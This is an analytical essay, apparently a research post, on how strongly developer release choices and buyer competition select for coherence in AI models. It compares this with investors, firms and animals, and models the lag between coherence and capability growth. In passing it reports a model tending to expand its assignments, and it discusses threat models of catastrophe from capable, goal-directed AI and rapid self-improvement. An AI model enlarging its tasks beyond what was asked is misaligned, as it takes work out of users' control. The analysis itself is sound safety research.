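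The next step removes releases for which developers did not compare models on anything related to coherence. Until late 2024, they mostly tested models on short questions and conversations. Long tasks became a normal part of release testing in 2025, and since then there have been nine successions at Anthropic, ten at OpenAI and eight at Google. The 2025 cutoff is a judgement about the industry, and some earlier tests surely rewarded coherence a little.

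It is much harder to say how often coherence changed the decision. Release decisions also depend on ability, safety, price and timing, and candidates from the same training recipe may barely differ in coherence. The low, middle and high estimates below assume that coherence changed the decision in a quarter, half and four fifths of the remaining cases. For transmission, they assume a third, three fifths and nine tenths.

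| Remaining after each step | Low (Google's line) | Middle (OpenAI's line) | High (Anthropic's line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successions in one lineage | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Developer compared long tasks | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| Coherence affected the choice | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| The trait carried over | 0.7 | 3 | 11 |

(The high estimate treats every succession since 2023 as a relevant comparison. The companies only supply the starting numbers, and the rates are not estimates for each company.)

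A large language model lineage has therefore probably had about three effective generations of selection for coherence at the level of releases, with a plausible range from fewer than one to about eleven. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two rates that nobody has published data on. A developer could narrow the range considerably by publishing coherence scores for the candidates it rejected.

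Three rounds of competition would do very little to spread a coherent variant. A variant with a 10% advantage that starts with 10% of all copies would have 13% after three rounds and 24% after eleven. To reach half of all copies in three rounds, it would have to double its numbers relative to its rivals each round. Chance also matters with so few competitors. If these three companies were the whole market, then by a rule of thumb from population genetics, the advantage would have to be well above 17% per round for selection to outweigh random drift.

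Deliberate choice selects more strongly. Suppose a developer trains four candidates whose coherence varies at random and releases the most coherent one. On average, that candidate is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so three effective generations would raise coherence by about 3.1 standard deviations. If the developer instead chooses by an overall score that has a correlation of 0.3 with coherence, the gain would be about 0.9 standard deviations.

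Either gain could be small in practice, because the standard deviation measures the spread among candidates that the same team built with similar methods. If the candidates contradict themselves on between 4% and 6% of long tasks, choosing among them can improve coherence only a little. Coherence could easily change more from one generation to the next, because the developer alters the data, the size of the model and the kind of work it does. This selection comes on top of the thousands of rounds of selection within each training run, which favour coherence only to the extent that it affects the reward.

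### What buyers reject

Customers can also select between models quickly. Tech Digest quotes a January 2026 statement from OpenAI that the vast majority of ChatGPT usage had moved to GPT-5.2, released seven weeks earlier. Only 0.1% of daily users still chose GPT-4o. But a chat product normally gives people the newest model unless they look for another, so these figures are better evidence of how fast a developer can move its users than of what users prefer.

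Companies that build software on these models choose more deliberately. Some of the best evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. Andrey Fradkin (2025) studied its records in *Demand for LLMs* and found that new models gained users rapidly, then levelled off in usage within weeks. Some took most of their usage from competing models, while others mainly attracted new demand. Many applications used several models at the same time.

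Because adoption is rapid, a buyers' round can finish before the next release two months later. Using several models makes switching easy, since an application that already uses two can move a task from one to the other within minutes, but it also lets a weak model survive. A company might use an erratic model to draft advertisements, where an odd result does no harm, and a steadier one to handle refunds. The catch-up formula assumes that variants compete for the same work, which these two models do not.

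Studies disagree about how strongly buyers respond to price. *State of AI* (2025), an analysis by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz of 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter's marketplace, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. It also found that users who adopted a model early, because it was the first to do their job well, tended to stay with it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a 10% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 10%. This larger estimate seems a better guide to how buyers respond to a price change, because better models usually cost more, so a comparison across models mixes the effects of price and quality.

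Price and quality also change so fast that they can hide a small difference in coherence. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra did, and the same as Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Sol costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did in July. If contradictions reduce the value of an assistant's work by 2%, a 20% price cut far outweighs the loss.

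None of these usage studies isolates the effect of unreliability. Their data include which model handled a request and what it cost, but not whether the customer had just received two conflicting answers. Unreliability probably matters to buyers when it is severe, as it did to the owners of the Stockholm café. It is unknown whether a mild inconsistency ever makes a customer leave.

The usual way of comparing models would also miss much of it. OpenAI advises customers who are about to switch models to run representative requests on both and compare the outputs, speed and cost. This is sensible, but running each request once doesn't show how much a model's answers vary between attempts. To measure that, a customer would have to repeat each request many times, as Hägele and colleagues did in the laboratory.

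Buyers have also lost one way to reduce that variation. Many models used to have a temperature setting, which controls how random each word choice is, and customers could turn it down to get steadier answers. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from its newest interface in October, advising customers to guide the model through instructions instead. This might make buyers care slightly more about how consistent a model is by default.

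Buyers' complaints can still influence the next model through the developer. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra from users who found it brilliant at hard problems but poor at working out what they wanted. It also tended to expand its assignments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company needed to make its models more pleasant to work with and promised to prioritize this in coming releases. If OpenAI succeeds, users will have influenced the next model without many of them switching. That influence would not necessarily favor coherence, though, because users complained about misunderstood intentions, and a model can misunderstand people consistently.

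For a rough upper limit on the strength of buyers' selection, suppose that customers treat a 2% loss from incoherence like a 2% higher price and reduce their usage by about 2%. A coherent rival that started with 1% of the market would reach half of it after about 230 rounds. If releases came every two months and every customer reconsidered at each one, that would take 38 years.

Many customers reconsider their choice of model less often. A customer who used GPT-5 until its shutdown in December 2026 and then followed OpenAI's recommendation would go straight to GPT-6.1 Sol. That customer would skip six generations in the main line and make one choice in 16 months. At that pace, 230 rounds would take about 300 years.

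## Longer records: traders, firms and organisms

Selection has had only a few years of model releases to act on. Investors and companies have competed for centuries, and animals for hundreds of millions of years, so the inconsistency that remains among them gives some idea of how much of it selection removes over longer periods.

### Who should survive in a market

In the 1950s, the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that selection can produce the same behavior as reasoning. Firms that lose money disappear, whatever their owners intended, so the survivors look as if they had set out to make a profit. The market selection hypothesis is the same argument applied to investors. Those who forecast badly lose their money to those who forecast well, until only the good forecasters influence prices.

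Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that Alchian's version was weaker than Friedman's. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a race "even if all the competitors loaf". If every AI agent on sale regularly undoes its own work, buyers can at best pick the one that does so least.

Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, proved the hypothesis for complete markets, in which investors can buy a claim on any possible future that pays out only if that future occurs. Suppose one investor knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, while another believes it is fair. Each sells claims on the sequences of tosses they think unlikely and buys claims on the ones they expect. After many tosses, about 60% have landed heads, and the investor who believed the coin was fair has sold nearly all of their claims on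 the sequence that occurred.

The proof also requires that investors are equally patient and that the economy's total output stays within fixed limits. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) showed that the result still holds when output grows without limit, provided that investors' relative risk aversion (how much they dislike risking a given share of their consumption) stays bounded, but that it cannot be extended much further. If risk aversion keeps rising, two investors who disagree strongly may still make only small bets against each other, so neither takes much from the other.

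When markets are incomplete, the hypothesis can fail more simply. Blume and Easley describe optimists who bid up the price of an asset so far that rational investors choose to spend more now and save less. This is the right choice for the rational investors, but it leaves the optimists with the wealth.

These results concern rationality in a strong sense that includes accurate beliefs. The investor who thinks the coin is fair may be coherent and still go broke. A coherent investor with accurate beliefs can also lose, because the market selects for growth in wealth and the investor may want something else. Suppose gamblers can bet on heads at even odds with the same 60% coin. A gambler's wealth grows fastest in the long run if they follow the Kelly rule, which here means betting 20% of it each time.

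| Gambler | Stake on each toss | Average log growth per toss |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the Kelly rule | 20% | 0.0201 |
| Switches at random between two stakes | 15% or 25% | 0.0188 |
| Consistently cautious | 5% | 0.0088 |
| Consistently maximises expected winnings | 100% | ruined by the first tails |

The gambler who keeps switching has no stable attitude to risk, but their money grows faster than that of either consistent gambler in the last two rows. Starting with 1% of the money, the switching gambler would overtake the cautious one in about 460 tosses. Blume and Easley report that in asset markets, too, investors with irrational rules can drive out investors with rational ones. An AI model that is consistently more cautious than its buyers want could lose to an erratic rival in the same way.

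### How slowly mistaken investors lose

Even where the hypothesis holds, selection may take a very long time to have much effect. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models an economy in which some investors are wrong about its average growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones eventually lose everything, but the paper's calibrations show that the process is "excessively slow".

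A calculation for the simplest model of this kind shows why. Suppose the economy grows by 1.5% a year with a volatility of 13%, and investors have a relative risk aversion of 3. These values come from Dumas, Kurshev and Uppal (2005), in *What Can Rational Investors Do About Excessive Volatility and Sentiment Fluctuations?* One investor knows the true growth rate, and another always believes it is 2.5%. The log of the ratio between their consumption then shifts towards the accurate investor each year by an average of

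(error ÷ volatility)² ÷ (2 × risk aversion) = (0.01 ÷ 0.13)² ÷ 6 ≈ 0.001

If the two investors start out equal, the mistaken one takes about 700 years to fall to half of the other's consumption, and about 4,700 years to fall to 1% of the total. Luck is also large compared with the trend, so after 676 years the mistaken investor would still be ahead about one time in six.

Yan also found that slight differences in preferences can let an irrational investor dominate the market. In the example, the mistaken investor would win in the long run if their annual discount rate were just over 0.3 percentage points lower than the accurate investor's. A slightly lower price could protect an erratic AI model in a similar way.

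Investors lose money much faster when they can make many mistakes at once. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, calculated that with many assets, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years, or about 11% a year. In models like these, the losses from independent mistakes add up, so if the investor in the example above made an equally serious mistake about each of 100 unrelated assets, the 700 years would shrink to seven.

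A general-purpose assistant is probably more like the investor who holds many assets, because it can contradict itself in hundreds of kinds of work. But the contradictions add up only if each one causes a loss. An investor's mistakes always lose money on average, because someone is on the other side of every trade.

AI developers also don't have to wait for wealth to accumulate. An investor's influence grows only as fast as their money, but a company that finds a better trading agent can put a copy in charge of every account the same day. Testing removes much of the luck as well. The investors in the example all live through one history, while a developer can try a model on 10,000 separate tasks in an afternoon. (This helps less with trading agents, since there is only one record of past prices to test them on.)

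### Erratic traders who stay in business

Dumas and colleagues studied overconfident investors, who come closer to being a hot mess. These investors put too much faith in a public signal, so they keep swinging between optimism and pessimism. Rational investors can profit from the swings, but they bet cautiously because the swings may get worse before they reverse. The overconfident investors eventually lose, but even a moderately sized group of them can last a long time and make prices more volatile. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) similarly concludes that whether such traders persist depends on how they and rational traders affect each other's returns, and on differences in the two groups' trading costs.

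This protection works poorly for AI agents, because repeating a trick that has already worked on one carries little risk.

Real traders can also persist for years while losing money. *Learning fast or slow*, which uses complete records from Taiwan, reports that day traders as a group lost money after fees in each of 15 years. Performance affected who stayed, but many continued after long periods of losses. New speculators also kept arriving, so the market always had unprofitable traders. Incoherence in AI systems could persist in the same way if each new generation of models brought new contradictions.

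Selection among investors can favour irrational ones. In *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015), all rational investors hold the same diversified portfolio because it gives each the best chance of avoiding ruin. Eventually one downturn bankrupts them all, and the survivors are irrational investors who happened to hold the few assets that did well. Exact copying makes this kind of shared ruin more likely for AI systems.

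*An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (2025) finds that the investors most likely to survive are conformists, who take their peers' beliefs into account when they interpret new information. The model splits an investor's expected error into bias and variance, as Hägele and colleagues did in their tests. Investors leave the market because they predict worse than others, so survival depends on total error, regardless of how much comes from bias or variance. Sohl-Dickstein made much the same point about what laboratories reward.

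### Why unproductive firms survive

Firms that make the same product differ widely in productivity, which suggests that competition removes inefficient firms slowly. The economist Chad Syverson found that within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th percentile. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios above five to one in China and India. A producer typically keeps 60–80% of its productivity lead or deficit from one year to the next.

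In practice, little of a firm's productivity advantage turns into growth. If an advantage of 1.92 turned fully into growth every year, a firm with 1% of the market would overtake a rival with the other 99% in about seven years. Giovanni Dosi and colleagues compared manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany and Britain, and found that changes in productivity explained roughly 15–20% of the variation in firms' growth, while the level of productivity explained much less.

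Part of the reason is that firms survive by being profitable, which is not the same as being productive. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson found that differences in demand affected survival more than differences in productivity did. Maximising profit doesn't guarantee survival either. Blume and Easley describe Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's result that firms maximising the expected value of their dividends hold only limited reserves, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts them.

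Some of this carries over to AI. Coherence is only one of the things that make a model useful, and usefulness is only one reason people buy it, so the advantage of being coherent probably weakens at each step. But competition matters when buyers can easily switch. Syverson studied ready-mixed concrete, which trucks can't carry far, and found that areas with many plants close together had higher average productivity and fewer very unproductive plants. A company that can change its AI supplier within minutes is in a similar position to a builder with a dozen concrete plants nearby.

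Deliberate change can also be much faster than competition. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave a group of large Indian textile firms free consulting on routine management practices, such as maintaining machines and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Competition had not forced these firms to adopt the practices, even though they were standard elsewhere. This supports the view that developers will fix incoherence by design. But many of the firms had not known about the practices or had doubted that they would help, and a developer could similarly overlook a problem that it does not measure.

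### Why corporations do not evolve like organisms

Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) answers Perry Metzger's prediction that evolution will continue wherever competitors with limited resources can pass on their characteristics. Metzger's argument closely resembles the reply from selection, and Yudkowsky objects that it leaves out the quantities. A later summary, *[SEQ RERUN] No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, lists what large cumulative changes require. Variants must differ a lot in both the trait and their reproductive success, and the two must be strongly correlated. These conditions must last for many generations, with accurate inheritance, new variation and frequent births.

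Companies have few generations and copy themselves poorly. A successful company may inspire imitators or lose staff who start their own companies, but these reproduce only some of its habits. So competition can remove bad companies without gradually building better ones.

Suppose selection adds one point to a coherence score in every generation, and each successor keeps a fixed share of its predecessor's score. If successors keep 30%, the score levels off at about 1.4 points after roughly three generations, because by then each generation loses as much as selection adds. If they keep 95%, the score levels off at 20 points, but takes about 60 generations to get most of the way there.

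This objection applies to AI models too, even though computers can copy them exactly. Exact copies of one model do not differ, so there is nothing to select among. Variation comes from new candidates and successors, which are not exact copies and can lose even traits the developer cares about, as GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have done. In that respect, a lineage of models is more like a line of companies than a line of bacteria.

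Developers do have one large advantage over companies, which is better records. They can keep the training data, scoring programs and old weights, while a company's founder can't write down everything that made the company work. If a developer reuses these records and tests whether the new model is as coherent as its predecessor, it can keep far more than 30% of a gain.

### Animals with inconsistent preferences

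Animals inherit traits much more faithfully than companies do, and have had far more generations, but some still make inconsistent choices. Thomas Waite (2001) let gray jays collect raisins from inside a tube, where going farther in presumably felt more dangerous. The birds preferred one raisin near the entrance over two farther in, and preferred the two over three that were farther still, but they did not prefer the one over the three. Sharoni Shafir (1994) found circular preferences in some honeybees choosing between artificial flowers.

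One explanation is that the animal rarely loses much by making these choices. Another is that they are not mistakes. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed that an animal can violate transitivity and still eat as much as possible, because the food in front of it is a clue to what it will find next.

The same reasoning can explain why an apparently irrelevant option changes a choice. Suppose berries take 1 minute to eat and provide 3 units of energy, while a nut takes 4 minutes and provides 8. In a poor area, an animal gets 1 unit a minute by searching for other food. The berries and three more minutes of searching would provide 6 units, so it should take the nut. In a rich area, it gets 2 units a minute by searching, so the berries and three more minutes would provide 9 units, and it should take the berries.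 Suppose also that a kind of seed that isn't worth eating grows only in rich areas. An animal will then get the most food by taking the nut when there are no seeds and the berries when there are seeds, although this will look irrational in a laboratory.

Inconsistency can also be a useful response to noise. Konstantinos Tsetsos and colleagues (2016) modelled a decision-maker whose brain adds random errors late in the decision process. Giving less weight to whichever option looked worse at each moment made the decision-maker's preferences intransitive but its choices more accurate.

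Some of the inconsistency in laboratory tests of language models may have a similar explanation. Buchanan and Foster's extra portfolio carried no information, but in ordinary conversation the list of options often reveals something about the situation. A habit of responding to the list could therefore be worth keeping. If so, selection would not remove it, and developers who trained it away might make the model less useful. The comparison has limits, since natural selection shaped foraging directly, while language models learned much of their behaviour by imitating text. Developers can also test whether a habit helps by training versions of a model with and without it, but nobody can run that experiment on a jay's ancestors.

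### The Allais problem

People also violate expected utility theory in predictable ways. The best-known case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used this version in 1979, with prizes in Israeli pounds:

| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing |
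| Second | 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 |

In the first choice, 82% of people took the safer option, and in the second, 83% took the riskier one. No utility function allows both preferences, because the second choice is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from each option. Anyone who prefers the safer option in one should therefore prefer it in the other.

The inconsistency is real but costs very little. In both choices, the riskier option is worth 9 pounds more on average (2,409 against 2,400, and 825 against 816), so someone who wanted only to maximise their average winnings would lose less than 0.4% by taking the certain 2,400.

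As a rough illustration, suppose the number of descendants were proportional to such winnings, and 1 in 100 important decisions were like the first choice. A consistent variant would then have an advantage of about 0.004% per generation. Under the catch-up formula, it would need about 120,000 generations, or 3 million years, to go from 1% of the population to half. Modern humans have existed for about a tenth of that time. Geneticists often put the long-run effective size of the human population at around 10,000, and at that size such a small advantage is hardly stronger than genetic drift.

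We would expect the Allais pattern to survive in humans because it does them so little harm, so its survival does not show that selection is always weak. Grace also warns against applying the human record directly to machines, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took people hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. How quickly a system becomes coherent depends partly on how hard it is to change, and developers can change a model far more easily than evolution can change a brain.

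A developer who wanted to remove the Allais pattern could generate thousands of similar choices and train on them. The human record is a better guide to inconsistencies that no one has thought to test for. If competition between models were the only thing correcting a flaw of this size, and a new model were released every two months, a consistent rival would need about 20,000 years to catch up.

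## Trends and forecasts: capability growth against selection

Waits of centuries mean little when the competitors change completely every year or two. Selection has to act before the next change arrives.

### How fast capabilities grow

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, using the method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR works out how long a human expert takes to do each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert five hours, although the model itself usually finishes much sooner.

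In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting that month that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with roughly a one in five chance of more than 40. By March that forecast looked too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours (with a margin of error from 5 to 66). In November, METR published an updated series with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months.

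The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

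Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

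The last column below converts each trend to a two-month period, which is about how long a model now waits for its successor.

| Measure | Earlier value | Recent value | Average gain in two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | 47% |
| Epoch's capability index | 136.6 (September 2024) | 162.5 (June 2026) | 2.3 points |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 6 percentage points |

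If a new release can handle tasks 47% longer than the previous one could, a buyer has little reason to stay with the older model just because it wastes 2% less of its effort.

### What success on a long task measures

Capability depends partly on coherence, because a model needs some coherence to finish a long task. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

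If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work, a five-hour horizon implies a 13% chance per hour and a 40-hour horizon implies 1.7%. Contradictions are only one kind of fatal mistake, so at the 40-hour horizon the chance of a contradiction that ruins the task is at most 1.7% per hour. For the horizon to grow by 47% with each release, the rate of fatal mistakes has to fall by about a third each time. Competition between models could hardly have caused this in the few rounds since 2025, so the fall must come mainly from training and from better tools and memory.

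This is good evidence that models contradict themselves less within a task, but it doesn't show by how much. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, about two thirds of its failures came from tasks it never solved. Those failures look more like missing ability than incoherence, although an agent could also fail a task every time because it contradicts itself in the same way.

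Time horizons, like most training rewards, don't account for wasted effort or contradictions between separate tasks. A general index can leave out even more. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about two points higher than Opus 4.7 on Epoch's index, although it was much worse at running a simulated vending machine. The margins of error overlap, but the index shows no sign of a decline.

### Work that is hard to check

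Most of these measurements come from tasks with a checkable result. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to other work. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the best models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates some "borderline above the bar".

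Performance in ordinary jobs seems to lag too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the published trends with data OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. Converting index scores into task lengths gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best models in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

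The true gap is probably smaller. If a fifth of the tasks that employees assign are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, an agent that completes all the rest will score only 80%. Critics have also questioned whether the index is the right basis for the comparison. But even a tenfold gap would mean that developers have reduced fatal mistakes mostly where a program can detect them. Selection is weakest in messier work, where contradictions may go undetected both in training and by buyers.

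### A simple lag model

The race between capability growth and selection can be put into a small model. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let C be the share of an agent's output that incoherence wastes. Each round of selection removes a fraction r of the existing cost. Each capability advance adds an amount a, because the new model takes on work in which it has new ways to contradict itself. With one round and one advance per release,

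new C = (1 − r) × old C + a

The loss from incoherence, C, stops changing when each round of selection removes as much as each capability advance adds. If a round removes a fraction r of the loss and an advance adds an amount a, this happens when r × C = a, so the loss settles at a/r. For example, if each round removes 10% of the loss and each advance adds 1 percentage point, the loss settles at 10%. A lineage that starts at 3% will then get less coherent and one that starts at 30% will get more coherent, even though selection and capability growth are the same for both.

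| Rounds and advances | Cost settles at |
|---|---|
| One round per advance | 10% |
| One round per advance, with releases twice as often | 10% |
| Two advances per round | 20% |
| Ten rounds per advance | 1.5% |
| One round per advance, but each removes only 2% of the cost | 50% |

The final level depends on how many rounds of selection take place per advance. Faster releases therefore don't change it if each one brings both an advance and a round of selection, but the lineage reaches it sooner. At 10% per round, covering half the distance takes between six and seven rounds, or about 13 months at the current pace of releases.

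A fixed r describes training better than it describes competition. If models compete for work and grow in proportion to their useful output, Price's equation implies that each round lowers the average share of output lost to incoherence by slightly more than the variance in that share between models. With an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, competition removes less than 0.3 points per round. If advances kept adding a full point per round, the average would rise until it settled at about 18%, assuming the standard deviation stayed at half the average.

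The amount *a* may also be negative. A new model with a better memory could waste less effort than its predecessor even before any selection, and the falling rate of fatal mistakes suggests that this has happened in software. But people tend to give better agents longer tasks. If the tasks are always at the limit of an agent's horizon, half of them will fail no matter how coherent the agent becomes.

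### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The balance could change if AI systems start to produce advances faster than anyone can test them. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026 looking for signs of this. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they estimated scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

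The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, so Anthropic's earlier scores may have been unusually low. Outsiders also cannot check the main conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Seven weeks later, The News International quoted its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calling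 recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Both statements could be true, because AI might do a growing share of the work while the remaining problems get harder, keeping progress at the old speed. But the October report deserves more weight for now because it is based on a measured series, while the later statement comes from an interview.

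Faster capability growth would matter most for kinds of selection that can't speed up with it. A developer can run its training and tests twice as often if it has the computing power, but a customer may still review its AI supplier once a year. A customer who chooses every 16 months already sees the length of feasible tasks grow about 22-fold between choices. If that length doubled twice as fast, it would grow nearly 500-fold.

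### Short generations and sudden takeoffs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks expected AI systems to evolve quickly because their generations are much shorter than those of organisms. This is true in calendar time, but the lag model suggests that short generations help selection only if several of them pass between capability advances. Hendrycks's argument would apply best to agents that copy and modify themselves while in use, because they could go through many generations without getting much more capable. It applies less well to model releases, since each new model is usually also more capable.

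People who expect a rapid takeoff draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They think self-improvement could take AI systems far beyond human ability within months or less, which would leave customers almost no time to choose between models. Published forecasts of this kind often rely on time horizons. Naam notes that in the *AI 2027* scenario, AI systems can by 2027 complete tasks that would take people years.

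Extending METR's trend gives a slower schedule. Going from tasks that take a working week (about 40 hours) to tasks that take a working year (about 2,000 hours) requires 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach year-long tasks in about 20 months, after ten more successions in a lineage. At METR's long-run doubling time, it would take three years and 18 successions. A coherent variant with a tenth of the market and a 10% advantage per succession would have 22% of the market after ten successions and 38% after 18. Even with this strong advantage, market competition would still be far from finished on either schedule.

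If a takeoff happened inside one company, the market would not select among systems, but training would still shape them. A developer could run thousands of updates before anyone outside saw the model, so coherence might still increase if those updates rewarded it. Sohl-Dickstein also allows that sufficiently intelligent systems might use their intelligence to make their own behaviour more coherent. If so, they wouldn't need selection to become more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests watching for this, because it would be a warning sign if intelligence and coherence started to rise together.

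Self-repair may not work reliably, though. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently compared with pears and corrects this by valuing the two equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that such failures are rarer than successful repairs but admits not knowing.

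In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. That is a little more than half to about four fifths of the current doubling time. In the lag model, a delay alone doesn't change the cost, because it postpones the next advance and the next round of testing and correction equally. But if a developer used the wait for one extra round, the cost in the standard example would settle at 5.3% instead of 10%. Amodei proposed the wait for safety in general, so whether it made models more coherent would depend on what developers tested.

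### How much coherence danger requires

A slow rise in coherence is reassuring only if dangerous systems need more coherence than they have now. Sohl-Dickstein's formula, in which effective capability is total capability multiplied by the share applied coherently, shows why they may not. Suppose total capability doubles with each generation while the coherent share falls by a quarter:

| Generation | Total capability | Coherent share | Effective capability |
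|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| 2 | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| 3 | 400 | 45% | 180 |
| 4 | 800 | 34% | 270 |

The fourth model is much less coherent than the first but has more than three times the effective capability. If an effective capability of 250 were enough to cause a catastrophe, the fourth model would be dangerous even if the hot mess hypothesis were entirely right.

An average share can also be misleading, because some plans fail after a single mistake. An agent with a 99% chance of following its plan correctly at each step completes a 100-step plan on only 37% of attempts. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 99%, but only if nobody reacted to the failures. Sohl-Dickstein argues that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent system with the wrong goal might seem cooperative until it was too late. Incoherence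 offers this protection only if people notice the early failures and treat them as a warning.

Grace thinks both sides are too confident. The pressure on AI systems to develop coherent goals has some finite strength, and disaster requires some minimum of goal-directedness. Both are empirical quantities that nobody has measured, so we cannot infer from the pressure's existence that it will be enough to cause a disaster, or how soon.

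Grace also doubts that buyers want maximum coherence. A household robot could consist of very many simple reflexes, such as raising its hands when it reaches the kitchen. It might tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do so, and nothing in its design would push it to become more coherent. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. Selection by such buyers would stop at a moderate level of goal-directedness, though that level might still be higher than is good for society, since buyers don't bear all the harm.

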